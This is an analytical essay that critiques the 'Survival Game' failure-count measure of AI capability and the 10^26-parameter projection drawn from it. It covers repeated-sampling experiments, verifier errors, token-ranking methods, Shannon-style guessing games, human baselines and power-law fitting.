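# Can scaling current AI reach autonomous performance on human tasks? Judging the 10^26-parameter projection

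## Deciding when a system can work without supervision

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, after another. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, published in February 2025, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Renmin University of China projected that models built as they are now would need 10^26 parameters to handle general tasks without supervision. Such a projection requires a standard for how well a system must perform before people can leave it alone. They base theirs on a test called the Survival Game, which scores a system by how many wrong attempts it makes before its first right one. If that standard is wrong, the 10^26 figure is wrong too, even if the measurements behind it are careful.

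### A queue outside a room

The test is based on a much simplified version of natural selection. The members of a species enter a room one at a time, and each must answer the same critical question. Any individual that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member survives. With N individuals, the number of failures X ranges from 0, if the first answers correctly, to N, if nobody does. The group's examples from human history are fire and tools as the answer to predators and farming as the answer to hunger.

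Zhan and colleagues make two changes to turn the story into a measurement. First, they treat the failure count X as a random variable. A task has many variants, and a small change to the numbers in a maths problem can change how many tries a system needs, so a single count means little. Second, they drop N, the length of the queue, because a longer queue makes passing easier and researchers would never agree on the right length. Instead, the subject keeps trying until it succeeds, and its score is the whole distribution of X. The score is better when long runs of failure are rarer.

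Questions that the system gets right at once add nothing to the failure count, so the test in effect skips the easy cases and measures the hard ones, as the group acknowledges. Unlike an accuracy score, which records how often a system misses, the failure count records how far off it is when it misses. The group thinks this makes the count a better guide to whether a system can be trusted with error-sensitive work such as autonomous driving. They also think it directly measures how much computing is needed for work such as proving theorems, where many tries are normal. The claim about theorems holds up better than the one about driving, for reasons given below.

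To decide when a failure count is hopelessly large, the group proposes an Infinity Assumption, which treats a count as infinite if it approaches the number of failures expected from blindly trying every possibility. Their example is a monkey typing at random until it produces Shakespeare's works. Because the vocabulary and the works are finite, the monkey would eventually produce them by going through every combination, but nobody would credit it with understanding the task. The group compares the assumption to treating the Sun as infinitely far away, and its rays as parallel, when measuring objects on Earth.

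Systems fall into three grades according to whether the mean and variance of their failure count are finite. At the Limited Level both are infinite, and the system does little better than a monkey typing at random. At the Capable Level the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The system can solve the task with a tolerable number of failures on average, but the number varies so much between cases that someone has to supervise it. At the Autonomous Level both are finite. The group adds that a system at this level could learn from the solutions it finds and so improve without an outside teacher. In their view, an artificial general intelligence should reach the Autonomous Level in at least every basic human task.

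### Why the thresholds are 2 and 3

Zhan and colleagues grade a system by comparing its failure counts with a power law. Under this law, the chance of exactly x failures is C·x^(−a), where C is a constant and a is the decay rate. A higher decay rate means that long runs of failure are rarer.

The mean is the sum of x times its probability over all x, which equals C times the sum of x^(1−a), where a is the decay rate. A sum of the form 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … is finite only if s is greater than 1. For the mean, s is a − 1, so the mean is finite only if a is above 2. The variance also depends on the average of x², which is C times the sum of x^(2−a). Here s is a − 2, so the variance is finite only if a is above 3. At exactly 2 or 3, the relevant sum still grows without limit. A system is therefore Limited if a is at most 2, Capable if a is above 2 and at most 3, and Autonomous if a is above 3.

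Every real run of failures is finite, so the table shows what the thresholds mean when runs have a maximum length. It covers three power laws cut off at different lengths, with counts starting at 1 because x^(−a) is undefined at zero. Each cell gives the mean, then the standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

| Decay rate | Longest run 1,000 | Longest run 1 million | Longest run 1 billion |
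|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24; 88 | 766; 16,000 | 24,200; 2.8 million |
| 2.5 | 1.9; 6.5 | 1.9; 39 | 1.9; 217 |
| 3.5 | 1.2; 0.9 | 1.2; 0.9 | 1.2; 0.9 |

With a decay rate of 3.5, someone can draw up a budget without knowing how long the worst run could be. With a rate of 2.5, the average settles but the spread keeps growing. With a rate of 1.5, neither settles, and any average depends mostly on where the counting stopped. The thresholds between these cases matter in practice even if no quantity is literally infinite.

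### What the bar demands of a system that can retry

In most of its experiments, the group took failure counts from a model's ranking of candidate answers. Working without supervision ordinarily looks more like an agent attempting a whole task, failing, and trying again. The bar for working without supervision is also precisely defined for such an agent.

If a system solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of exactly x failures before the first success is (1−p)^x·p, the geometric distribution. The mean number of failures is (1−p)/p and the variance is (1−p)/p², both finite for every p above zero. So a single problem can put a system at the Limited Level only if the system can never solve it. Otherwise, an infinite mean has to come from mixing problems of different difficulty.

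If p is the chance of solving a given problem on one try, the share of problems still unsolved after k tries is the average of (1−p)^k over all problems. For large k and small p, this is close to the average of e^(−kp), so the unsolved problems are mostly those with p around 1/k or less. Suppose the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), where a larger b means fewer nearly impossible problems. Averaging e^(−kp) over that density, with the substitution u = kp, gives a constant times k^(−b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that a density of this shape produces a failure share that falls as k^(−b), and that under mild conditions no other shape does.

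The share unsolved after k tries is the chance of at least k failures. The chance of exactly k failures is the difference between the shares unsolved after k and k + 1 tries. It falls one power faster, as k^(−(b+1)), so the decay rate is b + 1. The mean is finite only if b is above 1, and the variance only if b is above 2.

The share of problems on which the success rate is below some small p is proportional to p^b. To reach the Capable Level, that share must shrink more than tenfold each time p shrinks tenfold. To reach the Autonomous Level, it must shrink more than a hundredfold. For example, if one problem in a hundred has a success rate below 0.01, an autonomous system must have fewer than one in 10,000 below 0.001 and fewer than one in a million below 0.0001. This demanding condition concerns only the nearly impossible problems. A system whose success rates are spread evenly between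 0 and 1 solves half its problems at the first try, but it has b = 1 and a decay rate of 2, so the Survival Game puts it at the Limited Level.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, adapts the same proof and distinguishes two regimes. In the first, the failure share follows a power law in k. In the second, nearly impossible problems become rare so quickly as p approaches zero (as fast as exp(−c/p^α), with c and α positive) that the failure share falls faster than any power of k. A system in the second regime meets every threshold, as does one whose success rate never drops below some positive floor, however low.

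A few very hard problems can account for most of a system's failures. Suppose a system solves 99% of its problems with probability 0.9 per try and the other 1% with probability 0.001. It fails 0.11 times on average before solving an easy problem and 999 times before solving a hard one. The overall mean is 0.99 × 0.11 + 0.01 × 999, or about 10 failures per problem, and the standard deviation is about 141. The hard 1% accounts for 99% of the mean and practically all of the variance. Because the system succeeds on the first try 89% of the time, someone watching it work would be unlikely to guess the mean or the standard deviation.

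Both numbers are finite, though, so the system is at the Autonomous Level under these definitions. If even one problem in a million were impossible, the system would never finish it, the mean would become infinite, and the system would drop to the Limited Level.

### Experiments with thousands of attempts

Most work on this subject uses data from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper gave models many independent tries at each problem in five sets. Four sets covered mathematics and competitive programming, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3 had 10,000 tries at each problem. The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, where each try is a whole session of an agent reading and editing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had 250 tries at each of those.

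Repeated tries greatly increased the share of problems that models solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of faults that the model fixed rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250, when the best single-try system fixed 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, solved 0.27% of problems from MATH, a set of competition-style exercises, on a single try and 57% within 10,000. But no Pythia model, up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 tries. These models are now outdated, but the shape of the curves is still relevant. For most models and tasks, the gains followed a kind of power law, though there were clear exceptions, such as one Llama model on formal proofs.

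Schaeffer and colleagues asked where the power law came from, since the chance of continued failure on any single problem should fall exponentially. They reexamined the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and found that it does fall exponentially on each one. The power law appears only in the average, because a few problems with very low success rates dominate it once the others have been solved. Their fitted values of b range from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Adding 1 gives decay rates of about 1.2 to 1.4, well within the Limited Level. A model that solves most of a problem set within 10,000 tries can still need an infinite number of tries on average, if the fit holds for any number of tries.

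They also offered two conjectures about why the hard tail exists, and both matter for setting the bar. The first is that people who build benchmarks deliberately vary the difficulty, so that the problems are neither all easy nor all impossible. The second is that researchers write more about data with a striking pattern. If either is right, a decay rate measured this way partly reflects how people chose the problems.

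The newest work gives reason to doubt that the fit can be trusted all the way out. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that if an experimenter gives every problem the same number n of tries and records only how many problems had each number of successes, the results determine just n facts about the distribution of p (its first n moments). They do not determine the tail exponent, even with infinitely many problems. Singh and Singh built two distributions of difficulty that no experiment with 64 tries per problem could tell apart from these tallies. In the first, success rates are uniform between 0 and 1. In the second, they take only a limited set of values, none of them zero. In the Survival Game's terms, the first is at the Limited Level and the second is at the Autonomous Level.

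They then reanalysed the 10,000-try data that Brown and colleagues had released. For the larger Llama model on MATH, 3.1% of problems on average would remain unsolved after 1,000 tries. With ordinary sampling noise removed, results from 16 tries per problem are compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 tries, the range narrows to 3.08% to 3.19%, so forecasts moderately far beyond the observed number of tries can be good. But the levels are defined by what happens as the number of tries grows without limit, and no fixed number of tries can establish that without an assumption about the shape of the tail.

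Two results from the reanalysis illustrate the tail. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the larger Llama model solved one of the 127 problems 13 times in 10,000 tries and every other problem more than 20% of the time. That one problem adds about 6 failures to the mean and raises the standard deviation to about 96, close to the figures in the worked example above. On the competitive programming set, the model failed all 10,000 tries at 87 of the 140 problems. If even one of them is impossible for the model, the mean is infinite, but if it can solve each of them, say, once in a million tries, the mean is finite. Ten thousand tries are too few to tell which is the case.

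*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a practical way to avoid the infinite mean. It cites an earlier analysis of several models and datasets in which b was more often below 1. In that case, a system that must solve each problem before starting the next can get stuck and solve ever fewer problems per unit of effort. The paper instead proposes trying each problem once, setting the failures aside, and returning to them in the next round. With a large enough supply of problems, the average number of tries per solved problem is then 1 divided by the average first-try success rate, which is finite regardless of the tail's shape. In the worked example, this method takes 1.1 tries per solved problem, compared with 11.1 for a system that must solve each problem before moving on.

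Their experiments support this. With the rotation, a small Llama model solved 81% of the GSM8K problems in its first round. With the finish-before-moving-on rule, it had solved 34% after the same number of tries. On SWE-bench Lite, the rotation reached the same share of fixes with 17 to 36 times fewer tries. They also measured b for the small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and got 0.34, a decay rate of 1.34. The quantity that defines the levels is harder to measure for stronger models. They gave no estimate for two larger models because those solved nearly everything in the first few rounds and left too little tail to fit.

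The rotation stops hard problems from holding up the rest, but it does not make them easier. That is most of what one wants for a backlog of software faults, but not for a ward full of patients. Still, the rotation shows that the infinite mean depends on both the model and the rule that it must never give up, which is built into the Survival Game.

### Is it the right bar?

In the queue, oddly, a failure means only the loss of an individual to the species. That may be a fair model of evolution, but the failures of a deployed system usually have different consequences. In the experiments on SWE-bench Lite, one try cost less than a cent, so 999 failures before a success would cost about seven dollars. Nobody would accept 999 crashes, or even nine, before a car completes its journey, yet 999 failures count the same in both cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out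 that safety-critical fields set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. It lists the severity of failures as a separate dimension of reliability, alongside consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, and whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. The mean and variance of X don't measure severity, which makes autonomous driving a poor example for the group to have chosen.

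The queue example also assumes that every answer can be checked immediately and perfectly. Without such a check, retrying loses most of its value. Brown and colleagues tested the smaller Llama model on MATH and found that the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples rose from 82.9% at 100 tries to 98.44% at 10,000. When they had to pick one answer without knowing the solution, either by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

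Automatic checks can also be wrong. The same researchers found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different verdicts on the same code, and that 35 of the 122 problems in the programming set had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. The only GSM8K problem that the larger Llama model never "solved" in 10,000 tries had a wrong official answer. By the Survival Game's calculation, that one labelling error would be enough to keep the model's mean near infinity.

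Approving wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones, especially on hard problems, where failures are most common. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and also one wrong answer in a hundred. On an easy problem, with p = 0.9, the first answer it passes is right 99.9% of the time. On a hard one, with p = 0.001, each try has a 0.001 chance of producing a right answer and about a 0.01 chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so the first answer it passes is right only 9% of the time. Meir and colleagues prove that their rotation still beats other ways of allocating independent tries when the checker errs, provided its two error rates add up to less than 1, but this does not make the approved answers trustworthy. A system whose answers a person has to check is still supervised, so working without supervision requires software that very rarely approves wrong answers to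 hard problems. The group's idea that an Autonomous system could teach itself from the solutions it finds also depends on such a checker.

Recognising a handwritten digit has ten possible answers, so a system that never repeats a wrong guess fails at most nine times, and the mean and variance of its failure count are finite however poor the system is. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that infinity is an approximation. Their rule treats a count as finite when it is far below the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, but they don't specify how far. This loose cut-off is hard to reconcile with their description of the test as free of adjustable settings. In practice, the grade comes from the slope of a line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The slope is reasonable to measure, for the reason given in the first table, but it isn't the same as the mean or variance being infinite.

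The slope, or decay rate, also doesn't measure a system's overall level of performance. If one system needs a thousand times as many tries as another on every problem, both have the same decay rate, because multiplying a power law by a constant doesn't change its exponent. The group uses this fact to justify a shortcut in their measurements, but leaving out the constant is a serious omission for anyone paying for the tries.

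The obvious alternative is to require a certain success rate on the first try. The measured task lengths that forecasters use are based on this kind of criterion. If we take the group's definitions literally, the two criteria can disagree almost completely, as five hypothetical systems show.

| System | Success on first try | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 on every problem | 10% | 9 | 9.5 | Autonomous |
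| p = 0.9 on 99% of problems, 0.001 on 1% | 89.1% | 10.1 | 141 | Autonomous |
| p more often high than low, with b = 1.5 | 60% | 2 | infinite | Capable |
| p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | infinite | infinite | Limited |
| Always right, except for one impossible problem in a million | 99.9999% | infinite | infinite | Limited |

Most people would rather let the last system work unsupervised than the first. The Survival Game's verdict still has some merit, because a system that never quits will eventually get stuck on a problem it can't solve, with nobody around to notice. It needs to be able to recognise likely failure, as the reliability paper recommends, so that it can stop and call for help. Adding that ability would mostly resolve the objection.

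The two bars are ends of one scale, the number of tries N that a system is allowed, which was the length of the original queue. A first-try requirement sets N to 1, while the Survival Game removes the limit because researchers would not agree on one. But whoever hands over a particular job generally knows roughly how many failures it can tolerate. They can then measure the share of problems the system solves within N tries directly, by giving it at least N tries at each problem, without a theory of the tail.

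Long queues suit work in which a failure wastes only computing time and a machine can check the result. The clearest case is searching for a formal proof, because a proof checker accepts nothing false and the number of failures closely tracks the total expense. Software repair is a weaker case because the check is only as reliable as the tests. When every solved item in a backlog is equally valuable, a system should be judged by solutions per dollar, with the hard items passed to a stronger model or a person. Driving, surgery and moving other people's money should be judged one task at a time (N = 1), against a stated limit on the chance of disaster, and a finite variance doesn't help there. The 10^26-parameter projection is for "general tasks", which include all of these kinds of work.

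## Counting failures by where the right answer ranks

Zhan and colleagues had each system process a question once and score every candidate answer. They sorted the candidates from highest score to lowest and treated that list as the order in which the system would have tried them, although no system actually made repeated attempts. The failure count is the number of candidates ranked above the reference answer, the one answer supplied as correct. If an image classifier ranks "lynx" first, "tabby cat" second and "leopard" third for a photo of a leopard, it has two failures.

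This procedure assumes that a system works down a fixed list and learns nothing from its mistakes. A coding agent that reads the error message before its next try can do better. Ranking never gives more failures than a system would average by drawing a fresh answer at random each time. An answer in position r has a probability of at most 1/r, because the r − 1 answers above it are at least as likely and the total cannot exceed 1. So if the right answer has probability p, ranking gives at most (1 − p)/p failures, which is the average for random drawing. The difference can be large. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9, gives the right one 0.01, and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others. The right answer ranks second, so the system fails once by ranking but 99 times on average by random drawing.

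A proof or an essay has too many alternative answers to rank, so for longer answers the group ranked single tokens. The model receives the question and the first part of the human-written answer, and ranks its whole vocabulary as candidates for the next token. The failure count is the number of tokens that score higher than the human's. The human's token is then added to the text even if others scored higher, a practice called teacher forcing, and the model ranks candidates for the following token.

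Under teacher forcing, a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Take a solution of 200 tokens in which the human's token ranks first at 180 positions and second at the other 20. Token by token, the average failure count is 0.1 and the worst is 1. A system that had to find that exact text by trying whole solutions might try every combination of first and second choices at those 20 positions, 2^20 or about a million. Zhan and colleagues point out that the count up to a reference answer is an upper bound on the true failure count, since the reference is only one of the possible successes. This bound holds for whole answers but not for single-token scores.

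### Results by task

The language models in the main comparisons were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a large Llama 3 model.

| Task | Candidates to rank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ten digits | Linear classifier Limited, multilayer network Capable, convolutional network close to Autonomous |
| Classifying photos | 1,000 categories | Limited |
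| Finding the photo that fits a caption | All photos in the set | Limited, decay rates around 1.7 or below |
| Text search | All documents in the set | Limited, but close to Capable at matching Wikipedia titles to articles |
| Recommendation | All products, films, games, books, music or places in the set | Limited, decay rates below 1 |
| Coding | Tokens of a program or its output | Mostly Limited, with the largest models close to Capable |
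| Competition mathematics | Tokens of a worked solution | Limited, but close to Capable |
| Primary-school mathematics | Tokens of a final number | Limited, far from Capable |
| Multiple-choice questions | Tokens, with ten options on offer | Limited, decay rates below 1 |
| Factual questions | Tokens of a short answer | Limited, slightly better than multiple choice |
| Writing | Tokens of a human text | Limited in every subject and language |

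The digit task was a check on the test itself. A linear classifier only adds up weighted pixel values, a multilayer network adds non-linear steps, and a convolutional network also uses the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. Averaged over ten training runs each, the three systems ranked in that order from worst to best, as expected. Plain accuracy gives the same order, so the result supports the ranking of the systems more than it supports the levels. It is also weak evidence for the abstract's claim that AI reaches the Autonomous Level in simple tasks, because the paper tested no other simple task and describes the convolutional network as approaching that level.

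Larger models generally scored better, though the gains shrank. In question answering, the decay rate rose considerably between 0.5 and 16 billion parameters and slowly after that. The writing tests covered encyclopedia articles, code, patents, scientific and medical papers, online questions and answers, law, and web pages in nine languages. The researchers scored only tokens preceded by a long stretch of text, such as 1,000 words or more, so that the model had enough context. Models stayed at the Limited Level even on French and Chinese statutes, where recalling the text would have been enough.

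Some of these numbers cannot mean what the level definitions imply. With a decay rate of 1 or less, the probabilities over an endless list would add up to infinity instead of 1. The rates for recommendation therefore make sense only for a finite catalogue, where the failure count is also finite, as it is for digits. The group nevertheless concludes that users will see, "in statistical terms", infinitely many uninteresting items before an interesting one. A low rate is still a bad result, because it means the system does little better than chance on the questions it gets wrong.

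Recommendation results also depend heavily on the reference answer. The data record which film or product a person chose next, and any other answer counts as a failure, even a film the person would have enjoyed. The group attributes the poor results to how little a purchase history reveals about the next purchase.

Zhan and colleagues think the way AI training has developed supports their scores. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for successes, had recently worked for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and coding, where they found the best models close to the Capable Level. It was harder to apply to writing, where their scores were low. A simpler explanation for this match is that software can check a sum or a program but has no comparable way to check an essay. Reinforcement learning also depends on how often a model gets whole answers right by itself, which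 teacher forcing does not measure.

### Primary-school sums without working

By these scores, language models do better at competition mathematics than at primary-school sums. The group concluded that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and saw a significant difference between artificial and human intelligence.

The two results come from different tests. The school problems came from the Chinese set CMath and the English set GSM8K, and each reference answer was a bare number, usually of one or two digits. The group put a few examples before each question to show the format, then ranked candidates for the number without letting the model write any working. The competition problems came from the MATH set. Each reference answer was a full solution, and the model received every earlier line of it before ranking the next token.

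Suppose a baker makes 36 rolls, sells a third of them and packs the rest in bags of four. How many bags are there? If this is scored like the school problems, the model has to rank 6 as the most likely next token right after the question mark. If it is scored like the competition problems, the model is given "36 ÷ 3 = 12, 36 − 12 = 24, 24 ÷ 4 =" before it has to predict the 6, and it also gets credit for predicting easy tokens along the way, such as the equals signs. A hard problem scored the second way can therefore look easier than a simple one scored the first way.

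When examiners grade complete answers, the order reverses, and the school problems in GSM8K come out easier than those in MATH. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers the series that Zhan and colleagues tested. In it, the 72-billion-parameter model gets 91.5% on GSM8K and 62.1% on MATH, and the 7-billion-parameter model gets 85.4% and 49.8%. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports the same order for models of different sizes and from several developers when they wrote out their reasoning. One of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained to follow instructions, got 93.2% and 69.0%. A model that gets more than 90% of the school problems right can do basic addition and subtraction.

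Written working matters because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it writes down the 12 and the 24, it can use them in later steps. Otherwise it has to do all three steps at once. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites earlier research in which models could learn certain multi-step tasks only when their training text spelled out each step.

Answering without written working is still an ability worth measuring. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured it on 43 benchmarks ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written working). It found that frontier models such as GPT-5.5 could correctly answer, half the time, questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Many primary-school problems take less time than that,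 so the weakness that Zhan and colleagues found has probably shrunk. It was never a good guide to models' arithmetic in ordinary use, where they write out their steps. The same caution applies to CRUXEval, one of the three coding sets, in which the model has to state what a short program outputs.

### When many answers are right

Checking every attempt at a long proof would take a lot of work, so the group looked instead for an answer that a person had already written. They justify this with what they call the Scale-Invariance Assumption. It holds that the number of failures before any correct solution follows a power law, and that this number is proportional to the number of failures before one particular solution.

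If both hold, the switch doesn't change the decay rate, because multiplying every failure count by the same constant k turns C·x^(−a) into C·(x/k)^(−a), which has the same exponent. So the reference makes a system look worse by a fixed factor but doesn't change its level.

The algebra is correct, so the result depends on whether the assumption is true. The group writes of the second part, "We have not verified its correctness for now", and adds that whether it holds depends on the references, the tasks and the systems. The group does offer evidence for the first part, mainly the nearly straight lines in its charts of failure counts on writing tasks. But those charts count failures up to a particular human text, so they are evidence about the count up to any solution only if the second part is also true.

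A function that counts the even numbers in a list can be a single line that begins with `return`. It can also start by setting a variable to zero, then add to it in a loop, and that variable could be called `count`, `total`, `result`, `evens` or `n`. Suppose the reference starts with `n`, and the model ranks `return` and the four other names above it. The test records five failures, although each of those tokens could begin a correct function. After that, the variable's name is in the model's input, so most later tokens rank first and add zero failures.

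Multiplying by a constant k cannot correct this, because the true failure count is zero. The exponent can also change. Imagine a perfect system that lists all m correct answers to a problem before any wrong one. If the reference is equally likely to be any of them, the measured failure count is spread evenly from 0 to m − 1. Suppose the share of problems with m correct answers falls as m^(−c). The share of problems with exactly x measured failures is then proportional to the sum of m^(−c)·(1/m) over every m above x, which for large x falls as x^(−c). The system's measured decay rate is therefore c, which depends only on the problems. If c is 1.5, the test places this perfect system at the Limited Level.

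Real systems make mistakes, so the ratio between the two counts varies from problem to problem. If that ratio has a power-law tail and is independent of the true count, the measured decay rate is that of the heavier tail. A system with a true decay rate of 3.5 would have a measured rate of 1.8 if the ratio's rate were 1.8. For whole answers, then, reference scoring errs only by making systems look worse than they are. For single tokens, it can err in either direction because the supplied human text also makes the task easier.

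Programming would be a good place to test the assumption, because HumanEval and MBPP, the other two coding sets, come with automatic tests that accept any working function. Meir and colleagues counted real failures this way for a small Llama model on HumanEval and found the decay rate of 1.34 reported earlier. Doing the same for each Qwen model would show whether the resulting rates match those from ranking. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the share of problems solved by complete functions, which for the 72-billion-parameter model is 84.7% on MBPP and 59.1% on HumanEval. Those results support the group's advice that people should check such a model's code, and they don't depend on any assumption about reference answers.

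The assumption matters most in writing, where almost any sentence could continue in several ways, and makes no difference where a question has only one right answer, as with digits or a sum.

### Guessing games since 1951

Counting guesses until the right one is much older than language models. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) to estimate the entropy of English, the average amount of information per letter. He had a person guess each character of a passage until they got it right, knowing all the earlier characters, and recorded the number of guesses. This is the token-by-token Survival Game with a person in place of the model and characters in place of tokens.

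*Evaluating the Human Language Model*, a set of teaching notes, reports that the first guess was right about 80% of the time and the second about 7%, while about 0.1% of characters took all 27 guesses (26 letters and the space). If P(r) is the share of characters that took r guesses, the entropy lies between the sum of r·(P(r) − P(r+1))·log₂ r and the sum of P(r)·log₂(1/P(r)). For English, this came to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with about 4.75 if all 27 characters were equally likely.

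Later researchers replaced the human guesser with a program. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* ranked the characters by the probability a language model gave them and used the correct character's rank as the number of guesses. Zhan and colleagues use the same scoring rule but subtract one.

Zhan and colleagues use Shannon's measure of English, the number of guesses, to study the guesser instead, but the number depends on both. Even an ideal predictor, which ranks every character by its true probability, will often guess wrong because the earlier text does not determine the next character. A failure count therefore reflects this irreducible uncertainty as well as the system's shortcomings.

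In *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, Arikan (1996) proved a lower bound on the average number of guesses in the same setting, where someone asks "Is it this one?" about one candidate after another until the answer is yes. For M candidates with probabilities p, the average is at least (Σ√p)² / (1 + ln M), whatever the strategy. The logarithm of (Σ√p)² is a Rényi entropy, which gives unlikely candidates more weight than Shannon entropy does. Arikan proved a similar bound for every positive power of the number of guesses, and the bound for the square bears on the variance that the Autonomous Level depends on.

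Unlikely candidates can greatly increase the average number of guesses. Suppose one token follows 99% of the time, and the other 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens. The Shannon entropy is 0.21 bits, about a fifth that of a coin toss. Arikan's formula gives a lower bound of about 12 guesses on average. The best strategy takes an average of 51, with a standard deviation of about 575, even though its first guess is right 99% of the time.

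Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, had already proved that Shannon entropy gives no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses, since the average can be arbitrarily large while the entropy is close to zero. But when the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average is at least 2^H/4 + 1, so with 5 bits of uncertainty even the best guesser needs at least nine guesses on average.

Massey's result matters for language models because their standard training loss is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A token ranked r-th has a probability of at most 1/r, so a low loss forces the average logarithm of the correct token's rank to be low. Zhan and colleagues similarly describe this loss as the logarithm of the failure count. But the average rank can be huge even when the average logarithm is low. A model can come close to minimizing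 its training loss and still have a terrible failure count, because a few unlikely tokens account for most of it.

### How people would score

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that people may not reach the Autonomous Level on some tasks either, but they give no human results for any task, so the writing scores have no human baseline.

Shannon's figures allow a rough check for letters. The share falls 70-fold from one failure (7%) to 26 failures (0.1%), a decay rate of about 1.3. Counting guesses instead of failures includes the 80% guessed right the first time and raises the rate to about 2.0. These estimates are crude because each uses only two rounded numbers, and 27 characters are far fewer than a model's vocabulary, but both rates are well below 3. By the Survival Game's standard, a fluent reader of English would be at the Limited Level, or on the border of the Capable Level, at predicting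 English.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) directly compared people with models at predicting tokens in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. They had 60 people guess the most likely next token in passages from the web, showing them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a quarter the size of the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Zhan and colleagues tested, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

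Part of the gap exists because tokens are often fragments of words, which people are not used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on a podcast transcript, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses 36%.

First-guess accuracy doesn't measure the tail, so a second experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues is closer to what the Survival Game measures. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was. They used the answers to estimate the probability people would give to the real token. People did worse than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first, because some players found the scoring hard to follow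 and people who are bad at stating probabilities get worse scores. Neither experiment recorded how many guesses people would need, so a human decay rate can't be calculated from them. But a group that is wrong on 71% of first guesses is unlikely to outscore the models that Zhan and colleagues placed at the Limited Level.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* discusses the same comparison and cautions that models may do better than people partly because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. Both points weaken any claim that models are better writers than people, and they are equally good reasons not to use next-token scores to decide whether a system can write unsupervised.

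Shlegeris and colleagues explain that people can write better than GPT-2 yet predict worse because a predictor has to weigh all the plausible continuations, including names and facts that few readers know, while a writer needs only one reasonable continuation. A lawyer can draft a sound contract without being able to guess the next word of someone else's. Zhan and colleagues obtained the 10^26 figure from the prediction task, by ranking the next token of English web pages.

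## Extrapolating from measured models to 10^26 parameters

The largest model behind the projection has 72 billion parameters, and 10^26 is about 1.4 × 10^15 times as many. Zhan and colleagues first fitted a single decay rate to each model's failure counts. They then fitted a line relating decay rate to model size and extended it until the rate reached 3, where the Autonomous Level begins.

### Reducing failure counts to one number

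On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and its steepness is the decay rate. The measured failure counts follow such a line only part of the way. Below 10 failures the curve grows steadily steeper, and above 100 the points scatter. The group therefore fitted the line to counts between 10 and 100 and took its slope as the model's decay rate. On encyclopedia articles, code and general text, for models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the R² of the fit was very close to 1. (R² is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line.)

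A high R² over so short a stretch is weak evidence for a power law, because most smooth curves look nearly straight there. Suppose the natural logarithm of a system's failure count follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. This is a lognormal distribution, not a power law. The average failure count is 7.4 and its standard deviation is 54, both finite, so the system is at the Autonomous Level. Yet the grade from a straight-line fit depends on where the fit is made:

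| Failure counts used | Fitted decay rate | R² | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.86 | 0.998 | Limited |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.44 | 0.999 | Capable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3.01 | 0.999 | Autonomous |

Real failure counts may not be lognormal, although a lognormal distribution does steepen below 10, as the measured counts do. The levels depend on the far end of the distribution, but the fit stops at 100 in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The error could also run the other way. If a misspelling or an unusual name puts the human's token thousands of places down the list, the curve may flatten beyond 100, making the true tail heavier than the fit suggests.

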